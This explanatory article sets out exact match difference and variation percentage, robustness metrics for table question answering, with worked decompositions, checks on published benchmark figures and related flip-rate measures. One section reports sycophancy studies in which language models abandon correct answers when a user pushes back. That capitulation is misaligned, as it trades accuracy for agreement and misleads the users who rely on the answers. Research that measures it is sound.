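# Exact match difference and variation percentage as measures of how predictions change under input perturbation

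## What do exact match difference and variation percentage measure, and where do they come from?

Exact match difference (Emd) and variation percentage (VP) measure how a question-answering system's results change when someone alters the test input. Emd is the change in overall accuracy. VP is the share of questions on which the system goes from a correct answer to a wrong one, or from a wrong answer to a correct one. Both measures come from research on table question answering, in which a system uses a table to answer a question posed in ordinary language. The alteration is typically one that would not trouble a human reader, such as reordering the rows.

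*TABLEFORMER* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a prediction that changes when table rows are reordered. A table lists two songs, "Screwed Up" at 5:02 and "Ghetto Queen" at 5:00, and the question asks for the longest song length. TAPAS, a table-reading model from 2020 that builds on the language model BERT, incorrectly answers 5:00. Moving the first row to the end of the table doesn't change the facts or the correct answer, but TAPAS now answers 5:02.

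Row order matters because TAPAS flattens the table into one sequence of words and attaches to each word numbers for its position, row and column, so two orderings of the same rows are different inputs. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to a bias from the training data towards length values near the end of the table. If they are right, the correct answer on the reordered table is partly luck, because the reordering moved the right value near the end. One question cannot establish such a bias, so researchers count results over a whole test set.

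### The two-by-two table and the definitions

A perturbation is a controlled change that a researcher makes to a test input to see whether the system's answer changes. If the correct answer stays the same, as with the two songs, the perturbation is answer-preserving.

Most of this literature scores answers by exact match, which counts a predicted answer as correct only if it equals the reference answer, with no partial credit. In another example in *TABLEFORMER*, Spain and Ukraine have each won two silver medals, and the question is which nation won two. TAPAS answers only "Spain", which is wrong under exact match.

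Now run the system twice on N questions, once with the original tables and once with the perturbed ones. Every question lands in one of four cells:

| | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | C2C | C2W |
| **Wrong before** | W2C | W2W |

The song question belongs in W2C (wrong to correct). All the quantities follow from these four counts:

- Exact match accuracy (EM) before the perturbation: A0 = (C2C + C2W) / N
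- Exact match accuracy after it: A1 = (C2C + W2C) / N
- Exact match difference: Emd = A1 − A0 = (W2C − C2W) / N
- Variation percentage: VP = (C2W + W2C) / N

Exact match difference (Emd) is in percentage points and is negative when accuracy falls. For example, a system might answer 100 questions before and after the input is perturbed, with 55 correct both times, 29 wrong both times, 10 going from correct to wrong, and 6 going from wrong to correct. Accuracy falls from 65% to 61%, so Emd, which is the gains minus the losses, is −4 points. Variation percentage (VP) adds the gains and losses, so it is 16%.

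VP does not count every changed answer. If a system swaps one wrong answer for another, the example stays in the W2W (wrong-to-wrong) cell, which VP leaves out. Yang and colleagues call VP a "lower bound" on changed predictions.

### From image recognition to shuffled tables

The idea of measuring accuracy loss and instability separately is older than either metric. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two test sets for image classifiers, one for each. The first, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. Its score, the corruption error, is the classifier's error rate on the corrupted images relative to that of an older network, AlexNet. A "relative" version first subtracts the error on clean images, which makes it a counterpart of Emd. The second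 test set, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which an image changes very slightly from frame to frame. Its score, the flip probability, is the share of frame pairs on which the top prediction differs. Because it compares predictions with each other and not with the label, it also counts a move from one wrong class to another, which VP does not. When the scale of the image changed gradually, the network ResNet-18 changed its prediction between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time. The two kinds of robustness did not always improve together. Adding batch normalization (a technique that rescales a network's internal signals) to the network VGG-19 made it more robust to corruptions but less robust to small perturbations.

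Yang and colleagues, who do not cite that work, introduced VP for tables three years later. They shuffled the rows and columns of every table in the test sets of SQA and TabFact. SQA contains sequences of questions about Wikipedia tables, while in TabFact the system judges whether a statement about a table is true. For SQA, they reported VP and the accuracy before and after shuffling. The accuracy of the larger version of TAPAS fell from 66.8% to 60.5%, with a VP of 15.1%. Their own model, TableFormer, receives no row or column numbers and learns from relations such as "these two words are in the same row". Its accuracy was 70.3% both before and after shuffling, with a VP of 0.1%.

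TableFormer was designed to give the same prediction for any ordering of a table's rows. Equal accuracy before and after reordering would not have shown that it did, so an instance-level measure was needed. The paper attributes the remaining 0.1% variation to tables with duplicate columns, between which the model chooses at random. On SQA, a prediction counted as correct if the model selected the right table cells. This differs slightly from exact match on the answer text, but under either rule each prediction falls into one of the same four groups, according to whether it was correct before and after the perturbation.

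The other measure comes from *RobuT* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a much broader benchmark. It applies ten types of perturbation to the development sets of three table question answering datasets (WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL and SQA), producing 143,477 pairs of original and perturbed examples. The types are synonyms and abbreviations in the column headers, five kinds of change to the table's content including row and column shuffles, word-level and sentence-level paraphrases of the question, and a mixture. For each type, *RobuT* reports accuracy before and after perturbation, with the difference in brackets underneath. For example, the entry for TAPAS on WikiTableQuestions with shuffled rows is 48.0 / 40.6, with (−7.4) below it.

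The three metrics Zhao and colleagues name are the accuracy before perturbation, the accuracy after it, and a "robustness accuracy", which is C2C / (C2C + C2W), the share of originally correct answers that stay correct. The bracketed difference is not one of the three. TAPAS had a robustness accuracy of 74.8% on shuffled rows, so about a quarter of its correct answers became wrong. The ratio does not count questions that went from wrong to correct.

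Accuracy drops in RobuT are also not always comparable to drops under a random shuffle. For the question paraphrases, annotators used a small table model and had to find wordings that could change its predictions. This selects for hard cases, so accuracy should fall more on these paraphrases than on ones that ordinary users would write.

### When does a shuffle preserve the answer?

Moving a table's rows changes the correct answer to a question such as "which one is listed first?" If the question stays in the test set with its old reference answer, a system that reads both tables perfectly is marked wrong on the second. The question is then counted in the C2W cell, which worsens Emd and raises VP.

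The three table benchmarks deal with this differently. Yang and colleagues kept such questions and reported finding 4 among 1,800 in SQA, or 0.2%. But they found these by reading only the 125 questions that TAPAS got right and TableFormer got wrong, so 4 should be treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues left out questions about absolute table position before shuffling. For the third benchmark, *FREB-TQA*, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024) filtered questions using a list of 13 words, including "first", "last", "top", "next" and "after". This removed around 10% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions and 3% of those in TAT-QA, a dataset of financial tables and text. The filter would also discard "who won the title after 1990?", which a system can answer from a column of years in any row order. Wrongly discarding a question shrinks the sample slightly, which is safer for measuring Emd and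 VP than wrongly keeping one and corrupting the count.

### FREB-TQA and the pairing of the two metrics

Zhou and colleagues reported the two measures together. They credited the before-and-after difference to RobuT, named it exact match difference, and took variation percentage (VP) from TableFormer. When a perturbation involved chance, they gave means and standard deviations over five random seeds. They built a new benchmark because earlier ones mixed questions of different difficulty, so a fall in accuracy could mean that the system had found the wrong cell or that it had found the right cells and then miscounted.

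They therefore divided questions from four datasets (WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL, SQA and TAT-QA) into two groups. The answer to an extraction question sits in a single cell. A reasoning question also requires counting, comparing or calculating. The benchmark has 6,489 extraction questions and 2,101 reasoning questions, 8,590 altogether, from which perturbation yields 75,205 instances. These serve three kinds of test:

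| Test | Change | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Table structure | Shuffle all rows or all columns; move the row or column that contains the answer; transpose the table | Same |
| Relevant cells | Move the relevant rows to random positions | Same |
| Relevant cells | Delete the relevant cells, or replace the table with one cell reading "None" | No longer in the table |
| Changed values | Alter one or two values without affecting the answer | Same |
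| Changed values | Alter one or two values so that the answer changes | New |

The structure tests use extraction questions and account for 64,890 of the instances. They all leave the correct answer unchanged, and they are the tests with both Emd and VP scores. On transposed tables, for example, GPT-3.5 has an Emd of −17.32 points and a VP of 26.15%. The averages weight the four datasets equally, although WikiSQL supplies 6,013 of the extraction questions and SQA only 157, so one SQA question affects an average roughly forty times as much as one WikiSQL question.

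When the relevant cells are deleted, a drop in accuracy becomes a good result, because a system that still produces the reference answer must have got it from memory or from some regularity in the dataset. TAPAS scored 47.02% on the WikiTableQuestions portion with the tables intact and 2.80% after the deletion, which Zhou and colleagues count in its favour. TAPEX and OmniTab still answered some TAT-QA questions correctly after the deletion, and the answer to all of them was "2019". The assumption that deletion removes the answer is only approximately true. Three annotators judged whether the deletions made 100 WikiTableQuestions examples unanswerable, and they reached moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 (1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

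For the changed-value tests, annotators edited the tables by hand. One question asks who received the fewest votes in an election, and the answer is Olsson, with 4. Raising Olsson's count to 361 changes the answer to Leslie, who has 15. Raising Leslie's count to 1,500 instead does not change the answer. After the first edit, a system that still answers "Olsson" goes from correct to wrong even though its output is the same. A high VP therefore has different causes depending on whether the edits change the answer. For TAPEX on WikiTableQuestions, VP was 30.00% when the answer changed and 5.65% when it did not. Two people who had not made the edits matched the reference answers on 92.5% and 93.5% of a sample of 200. Their mismatches were often just a missing minus sign, so even a careful reader would not score 100%.

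### Later use

The metrics were then used on general-purpose language models. The revised version of *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering* (Bhandari, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formulas for EM, Emd and VP as above and applies them to twelve models from the Llama and Mistral families. It reports fractions instead of percentages. On WikiTableQuestions, rearranging the rows lowered EM from 0.36 to 0.30 for the models above 40 billion parameters, giving an Emd of −0.06 and a VP of 0.19. The paper also includes tests that alter or remove the answer, such as replacing "Bangkok, Thailand" with "Beijing" in a list of sports venues. It reports these in the same columns as the results for row and column changes, so readers have to separate the two groups before comparing them.

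Work outside table question answering measures the same things under other names, or measures only part of them. *NumPert* (2025) tests how language models judge factual claims whose numbers have been altered, including changes that turn a true claim into a false one. It reports accuracy with a signed difference from the original claims, which is Emd under another name. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of school mathematics problems, in which the second version has different character names or writes "$5" as "5 dollars". It defines a "flip" as a case where the model solves the original problem but fails the variant, which is the C2W cell alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich count any changed prediction as a flip, correct or not.

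## How do the two metrics together separate losses from gains?

Since Emd is the gains (W2C) minus the losses (C2W) and VP is their sum, anyone who has both metrics can solve for the two counts:

- VP − Emd = [(C2W + W2C) − (W2C − C2W)] / N = 2 × C2W / N
- VP + Emd = [(C2W + W2C) + (W2C − C2W)] / N = 2 × W2C / N

Halving each line gives the losses and gains as shares of all N questions:

- Losses: C2W / N = (VP − Emd) / 2
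- Gains: W2C / N = (VP + Emd) / 2

These formulas use the signed value of Emd. In the earlier example of 100 questions, Emd was −4 points and VP was 16%, so the losses are (16 + 4) / 2 = 10% and the gains are (16 − 4) / 2 = 6%.

Neither metric alone can separate losses from gains. On 100 examples, an Emd of −4 points could come from 4 losses and no gains, or from 40 losses and 36 gains. A VP of 16% could come from 16 losses and no gains, or from 16 gains and no losses.

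The formulas also convert the mean Emd and mean VP over several random shuffles into the mean shares of losses and gains. They cannot do the same for standard deviations, because the spread of the losses depends on whether Emd and VP rose and fell together from one shuffle to the next.

### Two systems with the same variation percentage

In the WikiTableQuestions part of FREB-TQA, Zhou and colleagues report almost the same VP for GPT-3.5 with shuffled rows and for TAPEX, a model trained specifically to answer questions about tables, with shuffled columns. The decomposition shows that the two results are quite different:

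| | GPT-3.5, shuffled rows | TAPEX, shuffled columns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 77.71% | 84.00% |
| Emd | −0.57 points | −4.91 points |
| VP | 11.31% | 11.09% |
| Losses, (VP − Emd) / 2 | 5.94% | 8.00% |
| Gains, (VP + Emd) / 2 | 5.37% | 3.09% |
| Losses in 875 comparisons (inferred) | 52 | 70 |
| Gains in 875 comparisons (inferred) | 47 | 27 |

GPT-3.5 gained nearly as many correct answers as it lost, while TAPEX lost 2.6 for every one it gained. Judged by VP alone, the two systems would look equally unstable. Emd alone would suggest that shuffling rows hardly affected GPT-3.5, because its gains and losses nearly cancel out.

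The counts in the last two rows are inferred, because Zhou and colleagues do not give the number of WikiTableQuestions items in this test. They selected 205 extraction questions and, for the structure tests, kept only those that fit within TAPAS's input limit of 512 tokens. All six systems' accuracies on the unperturbed tables match whole numbers of correct answers out of 175. For example, 84.00% is 147/175 and 84.57% is 148/175, and no other total up to 205 produces both figures. With five random shuffles, 175 questions give 875 before-and-after comparisons.

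One question can account for up to five of the 52 losses, so they may involve fewer than 52 different questions. Per shuffle, GPT-3.5 lost about 10 answers and gained about 9 on average, while TAPEX lost 14 and gained between 5 and 6.

### A check on published figures

The number of losses or gains can't be negative, so VP can't be smaller than the absolute value of Emd. For example, an Emd of −5 points and a VP of 3% can't both be correct, because the gains would be (3 − 5) / 2 = −1%.

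The two metrics are equal in size when every change goes in the same direction. FREB-TQA's detailed tables contain two such cases. Binder, a system in which GPT-3.5 writes a database query that a program then runs on the table, has an Emd of −70.86 points and a VP of 70.86% on transposed WikiTableQuestions tables. It lost 124 of the 175 answers and gained none. TAPAS has an Emd of −4.09 points and a VP of 4.09% on TAT-QA when the row with the answer moves to the top part of the table.

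The rule holds for averages too, provided that both averages cover the same questions and the same shuffles. Zhou and colleagues give 192 pairs of Emd and VP in their detailed tables, and 190 of them satisfy it. The two exceptions, in the preprint, are both in the SQA results for moving the row with the answer to the bottom part of the table:

| System | Emd | VP | Implied gains |
|---|---|---|---|
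| TAPEX | −4.66 points | 3.42% | −0.62% |
| OmniTab | −4.59 points | 4.34% | −0.13% |

Rounding to two decimals cannot produce gaps this large. A copying error could explain them, since in the same test LLaMA2 has a VP of 13.68 ± 2.54 on both SQA and TAT-QA. Or the two metrics may have come from different runs. A reader should compare the two cells with the version that Zhou and colleagues published in the NAACL 2024 proceedings before treating them as an error in the published record. Until then, it is safer not to calculate losses and gains from either cell.

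When the number of questions is known, the results can be checked more strictly. Losses and gains are whole numbers, so their sum and difference must be both odd or both even. For TAPEX with shuffled columns, the sum is 97 and the difference is 43. Both are odd, so they pass. The check is useful here because the WikiTableQuestions table lists the same VP, 11.09 ± 2.30, for both TAPEX and LLaMA2 under column shuffling, so one of the two entries may be an error.

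Assuming 175 questions, 46 of the 48 pairs in that table pass the stricter check. Both failures involve LLaMA2 on tables with a moved column. For example, when the answer's column moves to the back, an Emd of −4.80 points and a VP of 12.91% imply 77.5 losses. LLaMA2's VP is also lower when all the columns are shuffled than when just one is moved, which is odd because shuffling is the more drastic change. If one of the duplicated entries is wrong, it is therefore more likely to be LLaMA2's, and the 70 losses and 27 gains for TAPEX are probably correct.

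### Rates among correct and among wrong answers

The losses and gains above are shares of all questions. But a system can lose only the answers it had right, and it can gain only on the questions it had wrong. Two conditional rates take account of this:

- Loss rate among initially correct answers: C2W / (C2C + C2W) = (VP − Emd) / (2 × A0)
- Gain rate among initially wrong answers: W2C / (W2C + W2W) = (VP + Emd) / (2 × (1 − A0))

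For GPT-3.5 with shuffled rows, 680 of the 875 comparisons started with a correct answer and 195 with a wrong one. The loss rate was 52/680, or 7.6%, and the gain rate was 47/195, or 24.1%. For TAPEX with shuffled columns, the loss rate was 70/735, or 9.5%, and the gain rate was 27/140, or 19.3%.

In both cases a wrong answer was at least twice as likely to become correct as a correct answer was to become wrong, yet accuracy fell. This is because both systems started with far more correct answers than wrong ones. In terms of the two rates:

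Emd = (1 − A0) × gain rate − A0 × loss rate

Accuracy stays level only if the gain rate is A0 / (1 − A0) times the loss rate, where A0 is the starting accuracy. For TAPEX, which starts at 84%, that factor is 5.25. A gain rate higher than the loss rate therefore doesn't show that the perturbation helped.

RobuT's "robustness accuracy" is a conditional rate as well: it equals 1 minus the loss rate. Since Zhao and colleagues also give accuracy before and after, a reader can recover all the other quantities. Call the robustness accuracy R:

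- Correct both times: A0 × R
- Losses: A0 × (1 − R)
- Gains: A1 − A0 × R
- VP: A0 + A1 − 2 × A0 × R

Shuffling table rows in WikiTableQuestions lowered TAPAS's accuracy from 48.0% to 40.6%, and R was 74.8%. TAPAS answered 48.0 × 0.748 = 35.9% of the questions correctly both before and after shuffling, so it lost 48.0 − 35.9 = 12.1 points and gained 40.6 − 35.9 = 4.7 points. Zhao and colleagues do not give the VP, but it is 12.1 + 4.7 = 16.8%.

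The same calculation for the other two systems with large drops under row shuffling gives:

| System | Before | After | Emd | R | Lost | Gained | VP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 48.0 | 40.6 | −7.4 | 74.8 | 12.1 | 4.7 | 16.8 |
| OmniTab | 60.6 | 51.2 | −9.4 | 77.8 | 13.5 | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| TAPEX | 56.9 | 45.7 | −11.2 | 71.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 21.0 |

OmniTab's accuracy fell further than TAPAS's, even though OmniTab kept a larger share of its correct answers, because it had more correct answers to lose and offset fewer of its losses with gains. TAPAS is therefore more robust if one cares about the change in overall score, while OmniTab is more robust if one cares about the chance that a given correct answer stays correct.

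RobuT's figures can be checked for consistency. A system cannot answer more questions correctly both times than it answers correctly after perturbation, so A0 × R cannot exceed A1. Three of the 50 entries for WikiTableQuestions fail this check. One is OmniTab on mixed perturbations, with accuracies of 64.5% and 43.2% and an R of 74.0%. Its stated difference is −11.3 points, but the two accuracies differ by 21.3 points. A starting accuracy of 54.5% would fix both problems, so "64.5" is probably a misprint. The other two are GPT-3 on shuffled rows and on mixed perturbations, where A0 × R exceeds A1 by at most about half a point. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 on random samples of 200 examples and with some randomness in its answers, so figures from slightly different samples or runs could explain the excess.

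### What a "flip rate" counts

Recent papers often report a flip rate, and readers need to know which changes it includes before combining it with Emd. *Fragile Reasoning* counts only losses as flips. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a test of six language models on altered French inputs, does the same but divides the losses by the number of initially correct answers, so its flip rate is the loss rate defined above. The paper sorts the initially correct answers by margin, the gap between the model's probabilities for its top two answers. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest margins had the highest loss rate, a pattern that overall accuracy would not have shown.

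Other papers, such as *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), count every change of answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Under one type of perturbation, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their labels, but accuracy fell by 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.0 points for GPT-4.1-Nano. The paper concludes that GPT-4.1-Nano changed more correct predictions, while Qwen2.5-7B more often switched between wrong ones.

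These figures are consistent with that reading but do not establish it, because there are three unknowns (losses, gains and wrong-to-wrong changes) and only two measurements. If neither model ever swapped one wrong label for another, the flip rate would equal VP, and the decomposition would give 12.75% losses and 6.75% gains for Qwen2.5-7B, against 13.75% and 5.75% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Losses and gains would then account for the whole difference in accuracy. The (VP ± Emd) / 2 formulas need VP itself.

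### Negative and positive flips in model updates

The same two-by-two table applies when the input stays fixed and the model changes. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of replacing an old image classifier with a new one. In their example, users of photo software notice when a new version makes mistakes that the old one did not, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. Yan and colleagues call a loss a "negative flip" and a gain a "positive flip", and their negative flip rate is C2W / N.

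In one experiment, the same network was trained twice on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The error rate rose by only 0.05 points, from 30.24% in the first version to 30.29% in the second, but the negative flip rate was 6.44%. The positive flip rate must therefore be 0.05 points lower, at 6.39%. The counterpart of VP is the sum of the two flip rates, 12.83%, which means that retraining alone changed about one image in eight between correct and incorrect.

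Yan and colleagues then trained the second version to imitate the first, with extra weight on the images that the first had classified correctly. This reduced the negative flip rate to 2.35%, with an error rate of 30.47%. The decomposition shows that positive flips also fell, to 2.12%, which the negative flip rate alone does not reveal. They had to fall because accuracy barely changed, and losses and gains are equal whenever Emd is zero. The method made the update less disruptive by reducing both losses and gains.

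A large improvement can hide losses too. *Supplementary Materials for Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) reports an update to a different network with more training data that lowered the error rate from 35.34% to 23.81%. The new model still got 3.56% of the images wrong that the old one had got right. Since accuracy rose by 11.53 points, the new model must have corrected 15.09% of the images, or roughly four for each new mistake. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the use, and someone who has built other software around the old model's correct answers may care more about the new mistakes.

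Yan and colleagues also define a relative negative flip rate, for comparing updates with different error rates. It divides the negative flip rate by the product of the old model's accuracy and the new model's error rate, which is the share of losses expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. For the network trained twice, that product is 69.76% × 30.29% = 21.1%, so the relative rate is 6.44 / 21.1, or about 30%.

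### When a user pushes back

Losses and gains mean very different things in research on sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. In a typical experiment, the model answers a question, a simulated user objects, and the model answers again. Unlike in a test that shuffles a table, the model sees its first answer when it gives the second, but each case still falls into one of the four cells if the question has a known answer. A gain is then a correction of a wrong answer, while a loss is a capitulation in which the model abandons a right one.

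*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) challenged ten models on seven classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points.

There are two reasons for this. First, GPT-4 had an initial accuracy of 88.4%, or 7.6 right answers for every wrong one, so its gain rate would have had to be 7.6 times its loss rate to keep accuracy level. Second, the 30.3% figure from Laban and colleagues includes any change from a wrong answer, and on multiple-choice tasks the new answer may also be wrong, so it isn't a gain rate. Based on the averages, GPT-4 lost roughly 88.4 × 0.104 = 9.2 points, so a net fall of 6.4 points leaves about 2.8 points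 of gains. It changed wrong answers on about 3.5% of the questions, so about a fifth of those changes led to another wrong answer.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, examine the same problem in eleven recent models. They object that a single flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. They replay a conversation with and without one line of pushback to measure that line's effect. Much of the study uses 240 short moral scenarios, for which they do not treat any answer as correct. Emd and VP therefore cannot be calculated for these scenarios, and one can only record whether the answer changed.

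Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems to separate good changes from bad ones. In these problems, the model tracks two counters through a series of steps and outputs whether one of them ends up above or below a threshold. There are only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always produces the right one. For each of six models, they subtracted the rate at which it changed correct answers from the rate at which it changed wrong ones, adjusting for whether the answer was the model's usual one.

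When the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, this difference was +51.1 points (95% interval 35.4 to 64.8) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mostly dropped wrong answers. It was −16.5 points (95% interval −24.7 to −7.5) for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which was more likely to drop right answers.

The written calculations in the replies may explain this. Under most of the politely worded objections, Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% without pushback, and most of these calculations led to the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without writing out a calculation. When its reply to the fairly confident opinion contained no calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

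A low flip rate is also ambiguous, because a model can keep wrong answers as well as correct ones. In a further test on Sonnet 4.6, Huang and Zhang replaced the model's first answer with a full written derivation. A correct derivation made the model much less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. A derivation containing an error also made it less likely to abandon a wrong answer, at least when the user disputed the answer without proposing another. The first effect keeps cases in the C2C cell of the two-by-two table, and the second keeps them in W2W. Both lower VP, but only the first preserves accuracy.

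## Why can accuracy stay level while many answers change?

The number of correct answers lost nearly equalled the number gained when GPT-3.5 read tables with shuffled rows, and when Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice. The reason isn't obvious. A question with four options has three wrong answers and only one right one, so one might expect a disturbance to make far more answers wrong than it corrects.

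Changes from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct often nearly cancel, though. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons from public test records, each between a language model and a compressed version of it on the same questions. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. The median VP was about five times the median change in accuracy. In a separate experiment, Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. From one version to the other, 9.1% of the answers went from correct to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to correct, so accuracy differed by only 0.58 points. Singh presents this case because it is easy to read, and notes that it is the most extreme of the eight in the experiment.

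### Meaningless text in front of a question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) looked for the same pattern in recent models by putting meaningless text in front of ordinary test questions and measuring how often the models still answered correctly. They built ten texts, each 10,000 tokens long (about 21,000 characters), from a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk", after removing strings that are common in English. The texts contain nothing that could help or mislead a careful reader.

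The questions came from four benchmarks, with 500 each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Eight models answered with reasoning switched off, or at its lowest setting if that wasn't possible. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten contexts. Another model graded the answers.

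With 20 answers per condition, a question has a success rate instead of being simply right or wrong. Let s₀ be the success rate on a question without added text, and sⱼ the rate with context j. The change for that question is the average of sⱼ over the ten contexts, minus s₀. Zhang and colleagues summarise these changes in three ways:

- **Mean change:** the average change over all questions, which is the counterpart of Emd.
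- **Instability:** the average size of the change, ignoring its sign.
- **Worst-tail degradation:** the average drop among the tenth of the questions that suffered most.

Chance variation in 20 answers makes the last two scores positive even if the text has no effect, so Zhang and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess. Some of their results are:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without text | Mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
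|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, yet its success rate fell by an average of 19.7 points on the 50 questions with the largest drops. GPT-5.5 was the most stable model without reasoning, with an instability of at most 4.9% and a worst-tail degradation of at most 12.2 points on any benchmark. A model can also score low on these measures because it had few correct answers to lose. GPT-4.1's instability was only 1.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, where it answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with.

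The 53.2-point drop for Mistral Large 3 comes from 19 questions, and picking the worst questions after seeing the results exaggerates a drop. Zhang and colleagues therefore also picked the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the drop on the other half. The drop was then 61.7 points, with a 95% interval from 40.0 to 74.8. Its size is uncertain, but chance alone cannot explain it.

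Some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. One question asks which letter in a list of "vowels" has no vertical axis of symmetry. Without the added text, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, and with it, GPT-5.4 correctly chose E. Another question asks which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League. GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool without the text and wrongly named Napoli with it.

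The decomposition into losses and gains also works here, with the mean change in place of Emd and instability in place of VP. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, instability before the correction for chance was 6.5%, so losses and gains were 3.25 points each. The worst tenth of the questions had an uncorrected drop of 30.7 points, or 3.07 points when averaged over all questions, so it accounted for nearly all the losses. More generally, Zhang and colleagues found that the most improved and most degraded tenths together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

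### How instability differs from variation percentage

If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, instability equals the variation percentage (VP) averaged over the ten contexts. An answer that is right without the text can only change to wrong, and one that is wrong can only change to right, so all changes on one question have the same sign.

The two measures can give different results when answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time without context. Of ten contexts, five raise its success rate to 100% and five lower it to 0%. The average with context is still 50%. The opposite changes cancel before Zhang and colleagues take the absolute value, so the question adds nothing to instability. VP compares one answer without context to one answer with it. Here, one is right and the other wrong half the time, so the question's expected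 VP is 50%.

In general, if a model's success rate on a question is s₀ without a context and s₁ with it, and the two runs are independent, the probability that its correctness changes is:

s₀ × (1 − s₁) + (1 − s₀) × s₁

This is never smaller than the difference between s₀ and s₁, and it is 50% when both rates are 50%, even though the context then has no effect. VP therefore includes the ordinary variation between two runs, which instability is designed to exclude. So comparing GPT-4.1's instability of 4.3% with GPT-3.5's VP of 11.31% on shuffled tables doesn't show that newer models are steadier.

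### Which questions change, and for which model?

The questions that changed mostly differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's 50 most degraded questions, measuring overlap as the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on either list. The average overlap was 0.09, compared with about 0.05 for random lists. Two models therefore typically shared about eight of the 50 questions, compared with about five expected by chance.

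Measurement noise does not explain the weak correlation between models. When Zhang and colleagues split a model's answers into two halves and calculated the changes separately for each half, the two sets of changes correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro, so the changes are a repeatable property of each model. They calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

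Unclear wording did not explain the changes either. Three models judged whether each question was ambiguous or left out necessary information, but their judgments were unrelated to GPT-5.4's changes. Results tended to change more on questions where GPT-5.4 was uncertain, with a success rate near 50%, than on those near 0% or 100%, but uncertainty did not predict whether the change would be a gain or a loss.

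Random web pages and earlier question-and-answer exchanges produced the same effect in GPT-5.4 as long strings of nonsense, and even ten tokens of pseudo-words caused some instability. Which questions are affected depends partly on the text. GPT-5.4's changes with 10 tokens and with 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08, so testing with short contexts does little to predict which answers a long one will alter.

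### What more reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before it answers reduced both instability and the worst losses. Moving from no reasoning to low effort brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5 and raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy, measured without added text, from 81.2% to 87.9%. Moving from medium to high effort did not reduce either model's worst-tail degradation.

GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, so Zhang and colleagues asked it to think step by step:

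| Benchmark | Instability before | Instability after | Worst-tail degradation before | Worst-tail degradation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

The kinds of error help explain why the benefit varies. On the MMLU-Pro questions where the text harmed GPT-5.4 most, 61.6% of the new errors were in calculation. These mostly disappeared at high reasoning effort, but the model still sometimes misread the problem or applied the wrong rule. On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors were false facts, which a model can't correct by calculating more carefully.

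Training a model to follow instructions does not necessarily make it more robust. With 1,000 tokens of nonsense added to the prompt on the older MMLU benchmark, the base version of Gemma 4 12B had a mean change of −0.5 points and a worst-tail degradation of 24.5. The instruction-tuned version had a worst-tail degradation of 40.7, even though its mean change was only −0.1 points. Judged only by the change in accuracy, the instruction-tuned version would have seemed slightly more robust.

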